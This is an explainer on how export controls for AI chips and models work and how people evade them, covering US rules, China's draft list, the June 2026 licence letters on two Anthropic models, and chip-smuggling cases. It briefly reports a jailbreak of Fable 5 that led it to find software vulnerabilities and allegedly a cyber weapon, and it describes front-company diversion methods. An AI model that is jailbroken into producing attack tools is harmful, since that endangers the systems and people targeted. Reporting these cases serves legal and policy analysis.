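# Evasion of export controls on AI models through intermediaries and end-use claims

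## Which AI systems are restricted, and by whom?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge. They have traditionally covered weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has gradually extended them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Rules on AI models themselves are newer and much less settled, and much of the restriction on who can use a model comes from its developer's terms of service rather than from law.

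A barred recipient is a person or organisation to whom the law or a supplier's terms forbid supply. Evasion usually means that such a recipient gets the item or service anyway, either through an intermediary (any party between the original supplier and the final recipient) or under a false declared purpose. Officials call the result diversion, meaning that the item or service goes to a recipient or use that nobody authorised.

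In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports of technologies and other items, mainly through the Department of Commerce, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for civilian and dual-use items.

### Weights, hosted access and computing power

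An AI supplier can provide a model, access to a model, or the hardware that models run on, and each gives the recipient something different.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the files containing them can run the model on private machines, for any purpose, without the developer's involvement. They can also train the model further, such as to remove refusals the developer built in. The developer can't see any of this and can't recover the weights once they leak.

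Hosted access is use of a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The customer receives answers, code or the work of an AI agent, and the provider can keep records, refuse requests and close the account. In June 2026 Anthropic, under a US government directive, switched off its two most advanced models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody could have cut off a customer who held the weights in this way. Even with hosted access, though, a customer can save a model's outputs and train another model on them (distillation), and keep that model after access ends.

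Computing power means chips, or rented time on chips in somebody else's data centre. The recipient can use it to train their own model or run one whose weights they already have. Large weights are close to useless without it. Woodward and Rogoyski put Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which are, for practical purposes, the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer.

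One kind of supply can partly replace another. A company that cannot buy chips may rent them, and a company that an American provider turns away may run a Chinese model whose weights are free to download. A restriction on one therefore tends to push demand towards the others. Evidence about smuggled chips does not automatically apply to model weights, which do not pass through customs.

### How a US export control works

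A hypothetical sale illustrates most of the EAR's terms. Alder, a Californian company, makes servers that contain advanced AI chips. Before any servers ship, an Alder engineer gives controlled design files to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. This is a deemed export, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Alder then ships 300 servers to a distributor in Lisbon, which is an ordinary export. The distributor sells them to a data-centre company in Santiago, Chile. Moving them from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and the US rules still apply. Finally, the Chilean company passes the servers to another firm in Santiago. This is an in-country transfer, a change of user or use within one foreign country.

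At every step, somebody has to work out whether the deal needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for that particular transaction. This depends partly on the destination and the item's entry on BIS's Commerce Control List, which is identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are on the list, but the listing alone does not create a licence requirement for Portugal or Chile.

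The answer is different for the firm across town because its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is a group headquartered in Shenzhen. The group owns the firm through a holding company. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note on the rule, explains that since November 2023 a recipient whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced chips, even when the recipient is outside China. The transfer is therefore unlawful without a licence, even though the servers never leave Santiago.

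If the first Chilean company instead keeps the servers and rents most of their capacity to the Shenzhen group over the internet, no chips change hands, but an end-use control applies. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item or for what purpose, as well as on what the item is. Since November 2026 BIS has applied one to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned groups. It binds Alder only if Alder had knowledge when it shipped. In the EAR, "knowledge" covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, which BIS or a court can infer from warning signs that a seller ignored. If Alder's sales manager had read an email naming the Shenzhen group as the paying customer and asked no questions, Alder would struggle to plead ignorance.

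BIS also restricts exports involving specific organisations, which it names on its Entity List. Its standard for listing an organisation is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has engaged in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. An exporter faces extra licence requirements whenever a listed entity is a party to the deal. Anyone can check a name against the list, but a company registered last month will not be on it.

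An export that requires a licence may still be approved. BIS attaches a review policy to each licence requirement, which sets the default outcome, such as a "presumption of denial" or a "presumption of approval". BIS can change this policy without removing the requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but they still need a licence.

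### The only US listing for model weights

The United States has put model weights on its control list once, through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and created ECCN 4E091 for them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, describes its controls as the first export controls on AI models.

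The entry covered the parameters of a model whose initial and later rounds of training together took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach that total.

The entry covered only closed weights. The EAR does not cover technology that its owner has published, so it excluded open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download. ArentFox Schiff describes two extensions of this idea. First, a model built on an open-weight model was also excluded, unless the additional training took more than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Second, the 10^26 threshold could rise. The entry excluded any model that took fewer operations than a developer would need to match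 the best published model on widely used benchmarks, so each strong open release would have raised the threshold for everybody. Open models had become so good by mid-2026 that the entry, if still in force, would probably have covered few systems.

The licence requirement for in-scope weights applied worldwide to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS (2025) made an exception for companies from 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. American companies operating abroad could also use it.

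The exception depended more on who owned a company than on where its servers were. A German company could have kept the weights in Brazil if the facility met certain security guidelines. The German subsidiary of a Brazilian company could not have used the exception, and its licence application would have faced a presumption of denial. Ownership was probably the only sensible test because weights can cross a border in minutes, but applying it depended entirely on knowing who really owned the customer.

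Showing model weights to a foreign colleague would have been a deemed export, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States or a partner country. Without this exemption, American laboratories would have needed licences for many of their own researchers. US rules also covered weights produced abroad if the data centre that produced them ran on chips subject to the EAR, and fine-tuning or compressing the model did not remove it from those rules.

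BIS added a warning sign to its guidance for cloud companies about customers who wanted to train a model above the threshold and whose ultimate parent was outside the partner countries. It wrote that in such cases there was "a substantial risk" that the weights would go abroad without a licence, and that the cloud company should ask about the customer's export plans. In a hypothetical example that the law firm ArentFox Schiff drew from the regulation, the US subsidiary of a foreign group rents computing power, trains a model in America and sends the weights to its parent.

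In practice, no company ever had to comply with the weights requirement. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, until 15 May 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, noting that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed.

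No one has been penalized or prosecuted under 4E091, so how people would evade a control on model weights has to be inferred from cases involving chips and hosted access.

### What restricts a model now

Now that the entry has been removed, the US control list no longer restricts model weights based on the amount of computation used to train them. The restrictions that remain are piecemeal.

Closed weights are still subject to the EAR. An item that the regulations cover but the control list does not name is classed as EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but not to a barred user or for a barred use. On that reading, a US developer would normally still need a licence to send its unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List.

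BIS can also send a single exporter an is-informed letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a licence. This requires no public rule-making beforehand. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic had this single-company form. Such restrictions are the hardest for outsiders to follow because there may be no published text.

The heaviest controls are on computing power. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned companies predates the AI Diffusion Rule, and that exporters should keep seeking licences even though enforcement of that rule is paused. The remote-access rule of November 2026 extends the same policy to rented computing power, so that nobody can circumvent existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). These controls limit models only indirectly.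 A company that is short of chips trains weaker models and serves fewer users, but the chip rules do not forbid it from using a model that someone else hosts.

Some developers also use their own terms to refuse customers in certain countries, or companies controlled by owners in those countries, whether or not any law requires them to.

Judging a report of evasion requires knowing whether the restriction is legal or contractual. If someone violates an export control, BIS can impose fines and withdraw export privileges, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the violation was wilful. The control also follows the item, so it can bind a reseller in a third country who never signed anything. Terms of service bind only the people who accepted them. A developer that finds a customer lied about its location can close the account and, in principle, sue for breach of contract, but the breach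 alone is not a crime. The same conduct may also break the law if, for example, the customer is on the Entity List and receives something subject to the EAR, or if somebody opened the account with a stolen identity. A headline about "banned" users of an American model may therefore describe smuggling, fraud, or only a breach of contract.

Contracts give customers little protection against losing access to a model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the businesses that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy.

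### China's draft list

China, like the United States, seeks to control where AI models go. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing) and the others concern biomedicine and solar power.

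China has added 40 technologies to its export controls, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, which can be exported with approval, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

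In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the magazine journalist Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026) writes that a large model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. BIS chose the same operations threshold in 2025. Agents have separate tests, including the ability to break a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the subtasks. The ranking test looks awkward to administer, since an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when a competitor releases a better one.

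AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call on another. 荣 also lists apps, websites, subscription software and light versions that run on a user's own device as exempt. A company in Frankfurt could thus go on querying a closed Chinese model over the internet, but installing the same model on a server in Frankfurt would fall under the controls. It is less clear how the draft treats a Chinese provider that serves foreign users from its own data centre abroad, because the access is exempt but the model's weights have been moved overseas.

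The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 applies this exemption to specific models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify for restriction by its ranking, but its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size threshold and closed, so the exemption does not apply.

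An exemption for what is already public may not cover the first release of a new model. Early practice suggests that the authorities treat a first release as an export. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a trade-press report, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

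One case linked to the draft involved moving a company abroad rather than a file. Manus built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December agreed to a takeover by Meta for between two and two and a half billion dollars. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the acquisition in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that the deal was off. According to 荣, a research institute at Fudan University described the move as going abroad "by taking a bath", meaning washing off the company's Chinese origin. The prohibition is an official decision, but the claim that the affair hastened the new catalogue is the journalist's interpretation. It is plausible because the interim rules expressly cover technology whose owner or controller becomes a foreign party.

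Those interim rules apply today. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December. Until one takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it pass under foreign control. China's Ministry of Commerce can add other cases by notice. The registration requirement also covers exports already under way when the draft came out. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price.

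## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Suppose an American developer refuses to serve a company in Shenzhen, and the company buys access through a reseller in Singapore. The company sends prompts over the internet and receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The reseller may have broken the EAR if US law treats that exchange as an export; otherwise, it has probably broken only its contract with the developer.

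Even on the first view, many such sales would break no export law, because most exports need no licence. Something has to trigger the requirement, such as the buyer being on the Entity List or BIS sending the developer an is-informed letter. In June 2026 the US government used such a letter to cut off access to two running AI models. Nobody had enforced export controls that way before, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on it.

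### The letters of June 2026

The letter concerned two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. The company had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in Dawn.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or reexporting either model or transferring it within a foreign country. The requirement applied to every destination and to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). It also covered deemed exports, and so included foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

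Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night and left its other models running. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order applied even to its own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer in Boston also counted as a foreign person. According to the law firm note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), Anthropic said it could not single out foreign users at short notice.

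The two sides disagreed about the danger, though neither account settles whether access to the models was an export. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It said the technique involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a much more serious problem. In his account, as Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation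 of the risks.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting partners named in an annex from the requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

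Commerce evaluated "diversion risks" before granting the exemption, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor had earlier reported that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The officials' concern is not evidence that anyone gained access through a partner. Naming the partners also does not show what each one does with its access.

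Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. A licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, as quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). S&P Global called the reversal partial, but the quoted wording contains no exception. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. In return, according to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to search for flaws in its own security, report malicious use and plan later launches with the government.

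### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The power applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list.

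The second provision fits a worldwide ban badly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS normally sends is-informed letters about particular buyers. For instance, a letter might tell a chip-equipment maker that it now needs a licence to supply a given Chinese factory. Lutnick's letter instead required a licence for a paralegal in Toronto because of what military intelligence in Beijing or Moscow might do. One argument for that breadth is that, if access is easy to pass on, buyers in China and Russia could evade a ban limited to those countries by going through Toronto. But the same could be true of almost any product sold online, and BIS does not usually respond by requiring licences for sales to the whole world.

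Four members of Congress from both parties raised a procedural problem with the first provision in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may answer the objection for the military-intelligence ground, but less obviously for the emerging-technology ground, because the members were citing a process in the statute itself.

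Both provisions grant powers only over exports, reexports and transfers, so they apply to a customer typing into a chat window only if Anthropic is exporting something to that customer.

### The argument that access releases technology

A company makes an ordinary export when it sends or takes an item out of the United States. It makes a deemed export only when it releases technology or source code, where "technology" means roughly information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

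Model weights fit these definitions fairly well. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work directly with the files is plausibly a release. But a control on weights would not cover ordinary customers, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. To cover customers, the government would have to control either the model as a whole or access to it.

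Mayer Brown considers both steps new. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology cannot have referred to AI systems of this kind, because it has been there since at least 1996.

Officials did not publish a legal argument for the second step, and Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written during the dispute, reconstructs the argument Commerce would probably have made, which is based on distillation. If users can train a rival model on a model's answers, access gradually gives away what the controls are meant to protect. Anthropic had itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly have denied the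 risk.

The distillation argument has some force against an organised campaign of extraction, but it does much less to justify controlling all access. Distillation takes a great many queries, and someone who asks Fable to summarise a lease receives only the summary. Even a successful distiller obtains a different model that imitates some of the original's behaviour, not the original weights. A rule aimed at distillation would presumably depend on the volume and pattern of queries, whereas Lutnick's requirement depended on nationality.

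### How BIS had read its own rules

BIS answered a closely related question in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. These are published replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

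BIS's published guidance is not conclusive. BIS wrote it about conventional software, years before AI chat models could write working exploits, and the agency can change its position. Still, if BIS tried to penalise a reseller for selling hosted access, the reseller could cite that guidance. Anthropic could not have done so after 12 June, because it had received direct notice in the letter that BIS now took a different view.

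In a 2016 rule, BIS also addressed what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes its explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or architecture. Being able to distill the model looks like potential access, because the user could try to reconstruct something but has not yet done so. This argument is weaker for a laboratory that has already distilled the model, though even then the provider has revealed only answers.

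The essay also compares models with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a tool translates it into object code, which computers run but people can barely follow. The EAR's deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so a US company can give a foreign employee in its Boston office a finished program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer some of the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release either.

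The comparison is useful, but it concerns foreigners inside the United States, so it applies better to the engineer in Boston than to the one in Beijing. A company that sends controlled object code to Beijing has still exported it. The better argument about the Beijing user is that no program crossed the border. The comparison is also limited because reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, as the essay notes, whereas developers complain that rivals distil their models on a large scale.

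Tech Policy Press observed that Congress and BIS built these rules around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A hosted model, however, is always available to anyone with an account, so it is also hard in practice to say whether each account, session or reply would count as an export.

Under present rules, the case against treating access as an export is considerably stronger than the case for it. BIS's conduct since June fits that reading. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires a licence to ship chips to the data centre, and such a shipment is clearly an export.

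Other laws can still forbid the service. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. These sanctions rest on a separate statute that covers transactions as well as exports, so a reseller who supplies a model to a Russian customer may violate them even if no export has taken place. The statute is limited by the Berman Amendment, which protects trade in "informational materials".

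### Could a single answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also treat a model's answers as exports. If a model tells a foreign user how to build or operate an item that the EAR controls, the answer may itself be "technology". There would be no need to argue about whether it was released, because the provider has plainly delivered it to the user.

If a user abroad asks a hosted model for help with a controlled machine tool, and the model works out an unpublished method for making one of its critical parts, the provider has sent the user the kind of information that would need a licence if an engineer had emailed it. Most answers concern matters no control covers or repeat what is already in textbooks. The theory may matter most in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a previously unknown flaw and writes code to exploit it has produced something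 that no textbook contains.

In his letter, however, Lutnick named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Both Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay stress that he also did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop or use. The essay adds that banning access in advance concerns answers that do not yet exist, which again amounts to potential access. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading, in which BIS was worried about the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

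Rozenshtein argues that whether the worry about outputs could support a total ban depends on how well the provider's filters work. If they reliably stop dangerous answers, there is little reason to cut off everyone else, but if they fail often, a broad precaution is easier to defend. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how well the filters worked.

Under this theory, a developer might supply a barred recipient through a reseller for months without exporting anything, and then export controlled technology in a single reply. To avoid this, the developer would have to know who was asking and whether the particular answer was controlled, but a reseller hides who is asking.

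### Published models

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software from the regulations. The basic test is whether the material is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the exclusion reflects the same concern for free access to information as the Berman Amendment.

Openly released weights appear to meet the test easily. Once a developer has posted the files for anyone to download and share, the EAR no longer covers them, and a company on the Entity List can download them without an intermediary. The AI Diffusion Rule expressly exempted open weights, but with that rule gone, this conclusion rests on the general wording of section 734.7.

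The exclusion also limits the June approach, because BIS can send a letter under section 744.22(b) only about an item subject to the EAR. It could not use one to recall weights that a developer had already published, however capable the model. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick in their letter whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capabilities as Fable and Mythos. If so, the order would have stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models but left them free to run equivalent models on their own machines.

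Some releases fall short of publication. A developer that sends weights only to approved applicants, and forbids them to share the files, has a weaker claim to the exclusion. So does a company that trains an open model further and keeps the result private, since nobody has published the new weights.

It is less clear whether a developer can publish a closed model by offering it to the public as a service. The Harvard Law Review essay calls section 734.7 "a plausible out" for Anthropic. This argument creates a difficulty for the government, even though it looks weak at first because the public received answers and never the software. Either using Fable reveals its technology, in which case Anthropic revealed it on 9 June to everyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication, or using it reveals nothing and there was no release to control. The government could reply that customers accept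 terms of service that restrict what they do with the model, so it was never freely available in the required sense. The difficulty arises only for Fable, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public.

### The dropped lawsuit and the pending bill

On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225) and asked the judge to strike down the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models and their outputs were protected informational materials.

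Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of them says there that the case "was never just about Legion", but it ended without a decision on whether access is an export. BIS has not disowned the approach. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

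The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would remove most of the doubt. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to its banking committee. Congress Docket, another tracker, showed no further action by June 2026, and Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending at the end of that month.

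The US House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access wherever the Export Control Reform Act refers to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item subject to US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. For the definition to apply, the Commerce Secretary must also have determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

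The bill's definition of remote access covers more than hardware, although its sponsors have talked mainly about rented chips. Closed weights on a server in Virginia are an item subject to the EAR, so a user in Shenzhen who queries the model would probably be accessing that item remotely. The bill's changes to the penalty provisions refer to providing access as well as using it, so they could apply to a reseller who today risks only a breach of contract.

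Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The bill's passage is suggestive but not strong evidence, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. The Senate sponsors were careful on this point, stating in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access.

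On 26 June, during the dispute, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The Remote Access Security Act goes much further, but it would not itself bar anyone from using a model. BIS would still have to decide which remote access needs a licence and for whom. It would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

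## How do chains of companies hide the final recipient?

Sending an AI chip abroad is an export under any reading of the law, so the chip cases avoid the argument over definitions that arose in June 2026. Prosecutors have to show who the chip was really for. Their indictments and sworn complaints, along with a few guilty pleas, give the fullest available account of how goods pass through a chain of companies. No similar record exists for model weights, because the US never enforced its one control on them.

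### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in these cases. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or from resellers, who usually get their stock from distributors. There are only a few major distributors, but there are many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world.

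Suppose Alder, the hypothetical Californian server maker, buys 512 chips from Nvidia and builds them into 64 servers. A distributor in Lisbon orders the servers and sells them to a reseller in Santiago. The reseller sells them to Kestrel, an eight-month-old Chilean company that says it is opening a data centre. Kestrel is a front company, meaning it acts as the buyer to conceal the real one. The real customer is a group in Shenzhen that would have needed a licence to buy the servers.

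Nvidia can see little beyond its sale to Alder. Both companies are American and the chips stay in the country, so nobody needs an export licence yet. Nvidia may ask who the servers are for, but it mostly has to rely on Alder's answer.

Alder is the exporter and sees more. It has the distributor's order, a delivery address and probably a statement naming the intended user. It must also file details of the shipment with the US government, which is required for any export worth $2,500 or more, as a BIS special agent explains in a sworn court filing (Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). Once the distributor has the servers, Alder knows only what the distributor tells it. Distributors have a commercial reason to say little about their customers, because a supplier could otherwise sell to those customers directly.

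The distributor has to follow Portuguese and EU law as well as the EAR, which still covers the servers. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US agencies' phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". The distributor knows the reseller but may never hear of Kestrel.

The reseller in Santiago deals with Kestrel in person. It can check the company's registration, meet the director and see that the payment came from a Chilean bank, but it can't see that the money originally came from Shenzhen or that Kestrel has promised the servers to someone else. Chilean law governs Kestrel's company and bank records, so an American investigator needs the Chilean authorities' help to get them.

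Kestrel then ships the servers to the group's data centre in Shenzhen without the licence required for this reexport. The data centre's operator knows where the servers are, but China does not enforce American export controls.

Each company that sold the servers before Kestrel did could have answered truthfully about its own customer. An auditor who looked at any one of those sales might find nothing wrong.

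US law therefore covers the whole chain, but US investigators can't easily examine it. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but bringing one to trial requires an arrest and usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracking chips through a foreign company may be impractical unless its government cooperates, because investigators would need the company's records and might need to visit its premises. Nvidia and the server builders are not normally liable for what happens after resale unless they knew about the diversion.

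### A false customer inside the United States

Operation Gatekeeper, which the U.S. Department of Justice made public in December 2025, is the case with the most admitted facts. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

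The Wire China, a news magazine, traced the transactions through Hsu's plea agreement and other court documents. Hao Global was a shell company in Houston that bought its chips from Lenovo. Its first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) and cost $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was American, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

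Lenovo described the deal as "a standard U.S. domestic sale", and nothing in the court documents indicates that it took part in the scheme. Because the declared user was an American company, Lenovo had no export of its own to declare and no reason to apply for a licence. It could still have asked why an obscure Houston company needed nearly 500 of the most sought-after chips. Grunewald, speaking to The Wire China, questioned whether Lenovo should have done better checks.

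The second order came from a different buyer, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hao Global paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time Hsu said the user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first part of the order in Atlanta in February.

It is still not certain who controls Fortune Global. On paper, one individual owns the whole company. The Wire China concluded that Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, actually controls it, because somebody set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the magazine. This evidence is good but not conclusive, and a seller who had looked up Fortune Global in the ownership register would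 have found a person's name and no parent company.

The payments were also indirect. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the Justice Department. The Wire China found that two Chinese companies had paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Lenovo dealt with a customer in Houston, so it could not see which companies were funding the customer.

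The firms that handled the boxes knew even less. According to Fox, a representative of one warehouse company told agents that its orders typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. After the Atlanta seizure, the network moved to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fake brand, and that the export paperwork described the chips as adapters and other ordinary parts. According to The Wire China, investigators say these shipments went to Canada and were probably bound for China from there.

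The people waiting for the chips revealed themselves only after the chips went missing. In May 2025, BIS quietly removed a shipment from a New Jersey warehouse, and the network thought it had been stolen. A person connected to Fortune Global then offered an undercover agent $1 million to get it back.

The $160 million figure includes attempted exports as well as completed ones. Fox put Hao Global's purchases from its main supplier at $60 million or more, so the value that reached China may be well below $160 million. Many of the chips were H200s, whose export to China BIS now reviews case by case.

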